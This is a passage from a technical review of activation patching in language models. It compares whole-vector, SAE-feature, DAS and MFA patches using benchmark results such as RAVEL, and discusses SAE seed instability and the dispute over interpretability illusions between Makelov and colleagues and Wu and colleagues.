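| Whole vector | (1.5, 0.866) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Projection on u | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Coefficient of u only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Projection on the direction perpendicular to v | (0.75, −0.433) | 0.75 | 0 |

Even when the patch changes only the coefficient of *u*, a component that reads along *v* still gets 0.5. A real input with only the first feature would also have the vector (1, 0) and give the component 0.5, so this reading is not an error in the patch. A model can tolerate such overlap if its components don't respond to weak readings. Suppose this component responds only to readings above 0.6. It stays off after the coefficient patch, as it would with the real input, but patching in the projection on *u* instead raises its reading to 0.75 and turns it on.

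The last row removes the effect on *v*, but it weakens the first feature and produces a vector that neither feature would produce by itself. To get (1, 0), the experimenter has to read the first feature along one direction and write it along another. The direction (1, −0.577) is perpendicular to *v*, and its dot product with the source vector is 1, so writing 1 along *u* gives the right patch. The formula with PPᵀ can't do this because it reads and writes along the same directions.

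### Patching the coefficients of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn separate directions for reading and writing. Its encoder turns a vector *h* into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient fᵢ by a fixed direction vᵢ and adds up the results. What the decoder can't reproduce is the error:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + constant + error

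Researchers train the SAE on many activations to make the error small while using few coefficients at a time. Huang and colleagues' SAE turns vectors of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 coefficients. Training an SAE requires no causal model or list of features in advance, but the resulting features have no labels. To find the relevant ones, Huang and colleagues train a classifier to predict an attribute from the coefficients, then select the features to which the classifier gives enough weight.

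Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, give a clear procedure for the patch:

1. Encode both the base vector and the source vector.
2. Replace the chosen coefficients of the base vector with those of the source vector.
3. Decode the edited list.
4. Add the base vector's original error.

The constant and the unchanged coefficients cancel out, so the result is simply

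h_b + sum over the chosen features of (fᵢ in source − fᵢ in base)vᵢ

In the overlapping example, an ideal SAE would give both features a coefficient of 1 in the source run and 0 in the base run. Replacing only the first coefficient would produce the correct result, (1, 0).

Bogdanov and Huang use this patch on models that solve the same maths problem in two languages. They swap the values of all features active in both languages and measure how much the model's prediction changes. If the features play the same role in both languages, the change should be small.

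Some experimenters skip the fourth step and insert the decoded vector itself. Huang and colleagues do this in *RAVEL*, and so do Zhang and colleagues. The patch then edits the chosen features and also deletes the error. Suppose the overlapping example has a third coordinate that is 2 in both runs, and the SAE has no feature for it. The base vector is then (0, 0, 2). Keeping the error gives (1, 0, 2) after the patch, while inserting the reconstruction gives (1, 0, 0). If the output depends on the third coordinate, it will change for a reason unrelated to the first feature.

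In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the reconstruction error accounts for 1–15% of the variance of the activations. An error with 10% of the variance is typically about a third as long as the activation vector, if both are measured from their averages, so deleting it could easily be a bigger change than editing one feature. A simple control is to run the patch without editing any coefficients. The output must stay exactly the same if the error is kept, and if the error is deleted, any change in the output measures the damage from the reconstruction.

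Keeping the error preserves whatever the SAE has missed by leaving it at its base value, so the patch cannot transfer it. If the third coordinate differed between the runs and represented the feature of interest, no choice of coefficients could transfer that feature. An SAE patch therefore depends on the dictionary, the SAE's set of learned directions, containing the feature and on the encoder measuring its strength correctly.

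### From one feature to a circuit

A behaviour usually depends on many features in many layers. Marks and colleagues extend SAE patching to find them in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They train SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs of every layer. They treat each SAE coefficient at each token position as a separate part of the network, and include the SAE errors as parts too so that the description is complete.

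Marks and colleagues study subject-verb agreement by comparing prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a feature is the change in this measure when its coefficient takes the value from the other prompt. There are too many features to patch one at a time, so they estimate the effects from gradients. Nanda's linear estimate works well for most features but underestimates effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they average the slopes at ten points between the two values, which is slower but more accurate.

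Features whose effect exceeds a threshold become the nodes of a sparse feature circuit. A similar calculation finds the connections between them. Marks and colleagues test the circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance on agreement tasks, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison favors the features, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because some nodes in the feature circuits are error terms, each of which is an entire vector.

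One smaller circuit, with 86 nodes, handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer noun. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help move this number information to the clause's end. The mechanism is plausible, but the circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

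The error nodes also limit the explanation. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors from their circuits, performance fell sharply. An error node has no label and may bundle several features, so patching one raises the same problem as patching a whole vector, though the vector is smaller.

Unlike DAS, the method doesn't require a hypothesis about the computation, so it can find features the experimenter didn't expect. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) adapts it to tasks a model learns from examples in the prompt. The method can also work without a second prompt, by setting features to zero. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) argues that zeroing makes more sense for SAE features than for neurons, because a feature is zero whenever it isn't moving the activation away from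 its average.

Marks and colleagues used this version to separate two properties that always occurred together in their training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, the classifier identified the profession correctly in 61.9% of cases, but its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4%. The circuit behind its decisions contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues read examples of the text that activated each feature, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

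They couldn't do the same with neurons, because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to select the 55 neurons most responsible for predicting gender, removing those neurons left the classifier with 75.5% accuracy on profession and 73.2% on gender.

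## Do feature-level patches separate the content, and what do they leave out?

A patch confined to one feature should change what that feature represents and leave everything else alone. To check both, an experimenter has to test the same patch on several questions. Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark for this kind of test. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

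### Moving Paris to Asia

In the earlier example, a patch from Tokyo should change the continent of Paris but not its language. Huang and colleagues apply such patches at the last token of the city's name. The table compares the ideal result with that of a whole-vector patch:

| Prompt | No patch | Ideal continent patch | Whole vector, if it replaced the city entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Asia | Asia |
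| "People in Paris speak" | French | French | Japanese |

RAVEL has a score for each requirement. Cause measures how often the target attribute *A* changes to the source's value. Isolate, or Iso, measures how often the other attributes keep the base's values:

Cause(A) = share of patched answers about A that match the source

Iso(A) = average over every other attribute B of (share of patched answers about B that match the base)

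Disentangle(A) = ½ × [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

A whole-vector patch that turned Paris into Tokyo would have a Cause score of 1 and an Iso score of 0, averaging 0.5. A patch that did nothing would also average 0.5, with a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1. When a method averages near 0.5, we therefore need both scores to know what it did.

These are the average scores for Llama2-7B as of 2024, in percent. Huang and colleagues tested each method separately on entities and on prompt templates that it hadn't seen in training.

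| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Masked coordinates, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Llama2-7B answers about 95% of the prompts correctly without a patch, so leaving it unpatched would score about 48% if the two entities always differed in the target attribute. The SAE's average is no better than that. The whole vector's average is worse, so it often failed to transfer the target attribute and also disturbed the others. This is probably partly because the patch replaces only the last token of the name, and if a name has several tokens, the model can still use the earlier ones.

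The separate scores for cities show how differently the methods behave. They come from the test on new entities:

| Method | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| SAE | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| DAS, multi-task | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

The SAE patch left other attributes alone mainly because it changed so little. For the language attribute, it produced the source's answer only 5% of the time. DAS changed the target attribute much more often, but about half of the answers about other attributes no longer matched the base. Multi-task DAS, which also trains on questions about the other attributes, scored somewhat lower than DAS on Cause but much higher on Iso.

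On new verbs, multi-task DAS took this trade-off too far. It scored 90.2% on Iso but only 8.8% on Cause, so it had learned to do almost nothing. Ordinary DAS scored 51.3% on Iso and 52.3% on Cause. Averaging the two scores hides this difference, giving 49.5% for multi-task DAS and 51.8% for ordinary DAS. Verbs may be unusually hard because their attributes are so closely tied. A successful patch of the past tense alone would make the model treat one verb as having the past tense "jumped" and the present form "walks".

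Some city attributes were also hard to separate. With all five supervised methods, patching the country tended to change the language, and patching the latitude tended to change the longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Because the methods have different training objectives, their agreement suggests that the model itself ties these attributes together, at least at the sites tested. Separation also depends on the layer. For the country feature found by multi-task DAS, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

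### Whole-vector baselines on other tasks

The benchmark from Mueller and colleagues compares whole-vector patches with feature-level patches on several tasks. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the patched model's output matched the prediction of the task's causal model, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Masked SAE features" means that training chose which SAE features to patch.

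| Variable | Model | Whole vector | Masked SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour question: answer letter | Gemma-2 2B | 61 (100) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) |
| Colour question: place of the answer | Gemma-2 2B | 44 (77) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
| Colour question: place of the answer | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 49 (99) | – | 78 (100) |
| Science question: answer letter | Gemma-2 2B | 63 (100) | 70 (89) | 88 (94) |
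| Science question: place of the answer | Gemma-2 2B | 43 (74) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
| City's continent | Gemma-2 2B | 48 (62) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) |
| City's country | Gemma-2 2B | 49 (57) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) |
| City's language | Gemma-2 2B | 45 (56) | 53 (59) | 62 (70) |
| Carrying the one in addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

The whole vector's 100% for the answer letter isn't surprising, because copying the last token's final vector always reproduces the source's answer.

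The place of the answer is a better test. In the earlier question about the box, a patch that supplied only the place led to the answer B, while a patch that supplied the finished answer led to T. A whole-vector patch at one site can't give both outputs, so it must fail for at least one of the two variables on that pair. DAS can look for a separate subspace for each variable in the same vector. Mueller and colleagues attribute the whole vector's low averages to the fact that the test matches both variables to the same features, namely all of them.

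However, the whole-vector patch at the best site in Qwen transferred the answer's place 99% of the time. If a model computes the place before it looks up the letter, an experimenter can sometimes separate place and letter just by choosing the right layer and token. This worked less well in Gemma, where DAS improved the best result from 77% to 93%.

In the three city tasks, half of the prompts are about the patched attribute and half are about another one. A patch that did nothing would therefore score about 50%, or slightly more if some cities shared the attribute. Masked SAE features score at best 56% on country and 59% on language, which is weak against that baseline. Even DAS, which scores 67% and 70%, is far from separating the attributes cleanly.

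The addition task tests whether the model has a variable for carrying the one. The base problem 17 + 25 needs a carry, and the source problem 30 + 47 does not. If a patch transferred only the absence of a carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. DAS had some success in Llama but performed at chance in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may represent it nonlinearly.

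DAS was the strongest method overall, though its training can inflate a patch's effect. In every comparison, masks on SAE features had a lower average than masks on the vector's ordinary coordinates. Mueller and colleagues report that SAE masks did worse than every method except patching the whole vector. This is true for the science questions, but masks on principal components had lower averages than SAE masks on all six city results and most of the colour-question results.

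For the place of the answer, patching the whole vector at its best layer also beat patching the best masked SAE features in all four comparisons, two with Gemma and two with Llama. So a feature-level method isn't necessarily more selective than a whole-vector patch at a well-chosen site.

In the IOI task, Mueller and colleagues patched the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small. Their search over entire heads did best when it assigned the subject's position to three heads and the subject's name to a fourth. Patching subspaces of the heads' outputs, trained with DAS, instead of entire heads reduced the error in the predicted logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

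### Newer ways to divide a vector

The benchmark became the basis of a public competition later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two extensions of DAS from the only team that entered the relevant track. Both use nonlinear functions during training. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other also adds a small neural network.

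On Llama's city tasks, the simpler version raised the best scores from 83% to 89% for continent, from 64% to 79% for country and from 70% to 79% for language. The more complex version scored almost the same. The simpler version did not improve on DAS, averaging 53% against 54% for DAS, and the best result was 65% for both. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method can find a variable that the model doesn't have, so a higher score needs further checks.

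A different approach gives up the idea that each feature has the same direction everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which divides the space of activations into overlapping regions. An activation *h* in region *k* is approximately

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which activations vary within it, and *z* sets how far to move along each one. For example, one region of Llama's activations covers film genres, and its directions separate subjects such as fantasy and detective stories. The method learns the regions without labels. To test it on the benchmark, Shafran and colleagues trained a mask that selects which centres and directions to patch.

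The table compares best-layer results. The whole-vector scores come from Mueller and colleagues.

| Variable | Model | Whole vector | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2 2B | 62 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | Gemma-2 2B | 56 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | Gemma-2 2B | 57 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Place of the answer | Gemma-2 2B | 77 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Continent | Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
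| Language | Llama-3.1 8B | 57 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | Llama-3.1 8B | 53 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Place of the answer | Llama-3.1 8B | 68 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA did better than the SAE in every row and came close to DAS on Llama's city attributes. Its lead over DAS on continents is too small to mean much, especially since Shafran and colleagues scored MFA on the benchmark's validation data and took the other methods' scores from the earlier paper. For the answer's position, MFA did only slightly better than a whole-vector patch.

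Patching only the centres in Gemma barely changed the city scores but cut the score for the place of the answer from 80% to 39%. Apparently, the region an activation falls in carries much of the information about a city's attributes, while the place of an answer depends on smaller differences within a region. A centre also resembles an average of whole vectors, so this kind of patch can still bundle features, because replacing a centre moves everything the activations in that region have in common.

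### What a dictionary misses

An SAE patch can transfer only what its dictionary represents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. The SAEs explained 83% to 90% of the variance in the activations, leaving 10% to 17% in the error. These percentages don't measure how much the error matters for a given behaviour.

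A dictionary can also split a property across several features. Suppose one SAE has a feature for European cities, while a larger SAE has one for European capitals and another for other European cities. Patching only the capital feature in the larger SAE could make the model place Rome outside Europe, but it would do nothing for Milan. The patch would seem to work only partly because the experimenter chose one of the two relevant features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that SAE features change with dictionary size.

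The labels can be incomplete too. Shafran and colleagues checked whether published descriptions of SAE features fitted the texts in which the features were active. Features with a fitting description made up only 29% of an activation's SAE decomposition, weighted by the size of each feature's contribution. The figure for MFA was 96%, though annotators judged its parts differently. Some of the SAE features may be meaningful but badly described. Either way, anyone who chooses features by label will probably leave out features that matter.

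### Different seeds, different features

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. To measure this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order and changed only the starting weights. The researchers treated features from two SAEs as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

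On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. A simpler type of SAE had almost no unstable features, but it explained less of the variance.

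Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions. It did much less damage than removing stable features, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. This is reassuring for uses that depend on average performance over ordinary text, but less so for a patching experiment on one narrow behaviour, where a feature that rarely matters in general could matter a lot.

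Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. An experimenter who wants to separate a task from the spelling or format of its prompt may need the features that are hardest to reproduce.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same subspace in every SAE. For example, suppose a patch should add the difference (1, 0). The first SAE has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so patching its first feature transfers the whole difference. The second SAE has features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Patching either one alone transfers only half of the first coordinate and changes the second by +0.5 or −0.5, while patching both transfers the whole difference.

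Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data whose true features they knew. Most of the features had their own directions, and SAEs recovered them reliably. Another 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs found the plane but usually not the individual features, which reappeared only about 25% of the time. The experiment shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, though it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this cause.

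If patching assigns an effect to one SAE feature, the effect should therefore hold when the SAE is retrained with a different seed. Otherwise, the claim should be about a group of features. A good description of the feature can't replace this check. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced features with convincing automatic descriptions, but these features mostly failed to reappear across seeds.

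### Patching everything except the feature

Cause and Iso don't measure how much of the target attribute remains outside the patched feature. A complement test does. The experimenter copies the whole source vector but keeps the chosen feature at its base value. The earlier subspace patch adds PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) to the base vector. The complement patch adds the rest of the difference, which gives

h_b + (I − PPᵀ)(h_s − h_b)

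where *I* leaves every vector unchanged. The effects of the two patches don't have to sum to the effect of the whole-vector patch. The table uses the earlier model with coordinates for task, token, position and style, which are all 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. The chosen feature is the token.

| Output measure | Whole vector | Token only | Everything except the token |
|---|---|---|---|
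| 3 × token + 1 × position | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 × task × token | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × the larger of task and token | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, the token accounts for three quarters of the effect, and the rest comes from elsewhere. The second row is the earlier case in which the task and token have an effect only together, so neither patch has any effect. In the third row, the token is sufficient but not necessary, because the task can produce the same effect. An experimenter who ran only the feature patch would wrongly dismiss the token in the second row and could easily miss the role of the task in the third.

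The output measure has to be fine enough to detect what the feature patch leaves out. Suppose the logit difference between "Asia" and "Europe" is −4 in the base run and +4 in the source run, and the continent patch brings it to +1. The answer changes to "Asia", so the patch counts as a complete success for Cause. If the effects are additive, the complement patch raises the difference by the remaining 3, from −4 to −1. The answer is still "Europe", so a measure based only on the answer would miss the 3/8 of the effect that lies outside the feature.

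With an SAE, the complement patch starts from the source vector and resets only the chosen coefficients to their base values. It therefore carries the source's error term as well as all the features the experimenter didn't choose. To find out how much of the effect comes from outside the dictionary, the experimenter can run another patch that keeps all the base coefficients and replaces only the error term with the source's. If this patch has a large effect, no choice of features from that SAE can fully explain the behaviour.

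A complement patch is still a bundled patch, so its effect doesn't show which of the remaining features is responsible.

### How many dimensions carry the effect?

Instead of choosing one feature, an experimenter can rank the directions in a vector and patch more and more of them. The share of the effect after *k* directions is

share(k) = effect of patching the top k directions / effect of the whole-vector patch

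If the curve rises quickly, a small subspace accounts for most of the effect. As a baseline, for a vector with *d* coordinates, a random set of *k* perpendicular directions accounts for an average of k/d of the effect, as long as the effect is approximately linear.

Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used patches of this kind in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. Prior-data fitted networks are transformers that receive a table of examples and predict missing values. Like language models, they have a residual stream. In one of them, TabPFN, the residual-stream vector has 192 dimensions. Sharma and colleagues tested eight pairs of real datasets and chose 64 directions without using labels. In seven of the eight pairs, these directions carried 85–95% of the effect of the examples. A random set of 64 directions would be expected to carry about a third.

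The contrast was even clearer in a smaller network. When Sharma and colleagues patched the 16 directions most correlated with a signal's frequency, they obtained 68% of the full effect. Patching 16 random directions produced 6%, close to the expected 8%, so the size of the subspace alone can't explain the result.

Neither result identifies a single feature. A 64-dimensional subspace can contain many features, and the directions that carry most of one effect may also carry others. In RAVEL, patching more dimensions generally raised Cause but lowered Iso. Huang and colleagues tried DAS subspaces with 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions in 4,096-dimensional vectors. For most attributes, one of the larger sizes gave the best average score, although multi-task DAS could also score well with about 4% of the dimensions. A patch that replaces 2,048 dimensions changes half of the vector's dimensions,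 even if it is labelled with just one attribute.

### The whole vector as a reference

All these measurements depend on knowing the effect of the whole vector. An experimenter can measure that effect without training anything or choosing a dictionary, a number of dimensions or a random seed, so two people who patch the same site with the same prompts should get the same result.

Because the whole-vector patch also carries unnamed differences, it can reveal content that a list of features has missed. Suppose the whole-vector patch has an effect of 4, and patching all the named features together gives 3. The missing 1 could come from an unnamed feature that works alone, or from one that works only in combination with the named features. The complement patch can tell these cases apart:

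| Output measure | Whole vector | Named features | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × named + 1 × unnamed | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 × named + 1 × named × unnamed | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Without the whole-vector result, the experimenter would see an effect of 3 in both cases and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. In the second case, even patching the complement alone would suggest that the named features accounted for the whole effect.

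## Can a feature-level patch also succeed for the wrong reason?

A whole-vector patch can mislead because it changes too many features at once. A patch along one trained direction changes much less, but it can also mislead. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction to produce the same effect it later measures, so a high score shows that the patch works, but not that the model normally uses that direction.

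### Activating a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can succeed even when it is the sum of two directions that have no effect when patched separately. One is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the base and source runs but has no effect on later layers. The other is a dormant pathway, which could affect later layers but has the same value in both runs.

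Patching either direction alone doesn't change the output, because later layers don't read the disconnected direction and the dormant direction has the same value in both runs. Patching along the diagonal between them does change the output, because a subspace patch reads and writes along the same direction. The difference it reads comes from the disconnected direction, and it writes some of that difference into the dormant one.

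Suppose the source vector minus the base vector is (1, 0), and the output measure has the gradient (0, 1), so it depends only on the second coordinate:

| Patch | Vector added to the base | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 0), the disconnected direction | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (0, 1), the dormant direction | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
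| Along the other diagonal (0.71, −0.71) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The whole-vector patch has no effect because the two runs don't differ in the coordinate that the output depends on, but copying only part of the difference does change the output.

MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, an MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. The hidden layer therefore has at least 2,304 perpendicular directions that can't affect the rest of the model, though activations along them can still vary with the input.

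### Names and facts

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the IOI task. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary and John …, John gave" and "John and Mary …, John gave". Here, only a patch that carries the position to avoid should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". They used DAS to train one direction in the hidden layer of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The test prompts had new names, objects, places and templates.

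Switching the whole input doesn't change the answer here, so recovery isn't a useful measure. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
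| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues removed nearly half of the logit difference by patching one direction inside the MLP, even though patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect depended on the part of it that can't influence the output by itself. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't contain a mechanism learned in training.

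They found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, they trained a direction in an MLP so that patching along it would change the model's answer, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches worked well, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

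The result also bears on ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix. At layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction. Without the disconnected part, every change scored below 0.001 on a scale from 0 (no rise in the new answer's probability) to 1 (certainty). This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can successfully edit a fact at layers that don't seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored, though opening a dormant pathway is not a defect in an edit, since the aim is to change the model.

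The evidence for the residual-stream direction in the IOI task was much stronger. About 91% of its length lay in the 192 dimensions that three name mover heads read, while a random direction would have about half its length there. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which those heads' attention was most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to send the position signal also write to the patched direction.

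Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend using DAS on the residual stream, where every earlier update at that position must pass through the patched vector, whereas information can bypass an MLP. They also recommend checking a direction by means other than its effect on the output. Their own checks relied on a circuit that other researchers had already mapped, and most features have no such mapped circuit.

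### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". In their view, these effects reveal how a network represents information across many neurons.

Their main technical argument uses a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. The network turns an input *x* into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals *x*. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third coordinate changes the output to 5. Both sides consider this a good patch. Patching along the diagonal of the first two coordinates instead gives the hidden vector (3, 2, 1) and also changes the output to 5, but Makelov and colleagues call this patch illusory.

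Makelov and colleagues distinguish good directions from illusory ones by removing the disconnected part and checking whether the effect remains. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the good direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching this remainder gives an output of only 1.8. The test would therefore classify the good direction as illusory, because only 20% of its effect remains.

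That percentage depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. A subspace patch requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. Their broader point still holds, because the rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the test can be more informative there.

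Wu and colleagues also argue that we should expect genuine representations to have disconnected parts, because real inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and the differences between those activations can include directions that have no effect on later layers. They add that a network can compute the same thing in several ways at once. The expression *x* − *x* + *x* equals *x*, but we can read it as two copies of the input plus a term that cancels one of them. Similarly, the diagonals in the earlier two-coordinate example have effects of 0.5 and −0.5, so we can say either that the change between the runs doesn't affect the output or that it carries two signals that cancel out.

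Their remaining objections concern the experiments:

- **The MLP direction rarely changed the answer.** Wu and colleagues read an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. GPT-2 solves about 92% of these prompts, and DAS had reached accuracies around 85% in their own earlier research.
- **The percentage reduction can exaggerate small changes.** If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about 50% of the logit difference but hardly changes the model's behaviour.
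- **The factual-recall directions had only one training pair each.** DAS could succeed by learning to return the source's answer. Directions trained this way would probably not work for other facts.

The last objection is strong, because a direction that fits one pair is weak evidence of anything general. The objection to the percentages matters less for these IOI prompts. Their average logit difference was about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is about 1.6 logits, which lowers the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 33:1 to 6:1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components in this circuit contribute to the answer, so one component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

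### What the two sides still dispute

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the IOI task, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions.

The two groups disagree about what to conclude when patching a direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the MLP contains two strong signals that almost exactly cancel. They argue that such directions should exist in nearly every MLP between two components that exchange a feature through the residual stream, whatever the MLP's weights are. It would be surprising if all those MLPs took part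 in the computation.

They also disagree about which units an explanation should use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the natural one and the good direction look like a combination. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues object to this mixing because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs, but that is a judgement about what makes a good explanation, and no patching experiment can settle it.

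The MLP direction supports the claim that a patch can change the answer. However, the −8% from the whole-component patch is evidence against the stronger claim that GPT-2 normally sends the position signal through this MLP. The result with random weights is also hard to reconcile with a mechanism learned in that MLP.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, even the well-supported residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% compared with 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with their sum rule for perpendicular parts. To first order, the parts' effects add up to the whole vector's effect, so one part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

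Sometimes this is harmless. In the earlier case where one feature contributed 1.5 and the others −0.5, a perfect patch of that feature should exceed the whole-vector effect. But an excess can also arise when only one feature changes. Suppose the change is again (1, 0), but the gradient is now (1, 1), so the output reads both coordinates:

| Patch | Vector added to the base | Effect on the output |
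|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (1, 0), the direction of the actual change | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0.924, 0.383), the best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Along (−0.383, 0.924), its complement | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The vectors are rounded. The best direction lies halfway between the change and the gradient. It transfers a little less of the change but adds 0.354 to the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. The complement subtracts the same amount. No second feature opposes the first, and the best direction doesn't represent the feature more accurately than (1, 0) does.

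If all prompt pairs share one readout direction, and θ is the angle between that direction and the average change, then

largest effect of one direction / whole-vector effect = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

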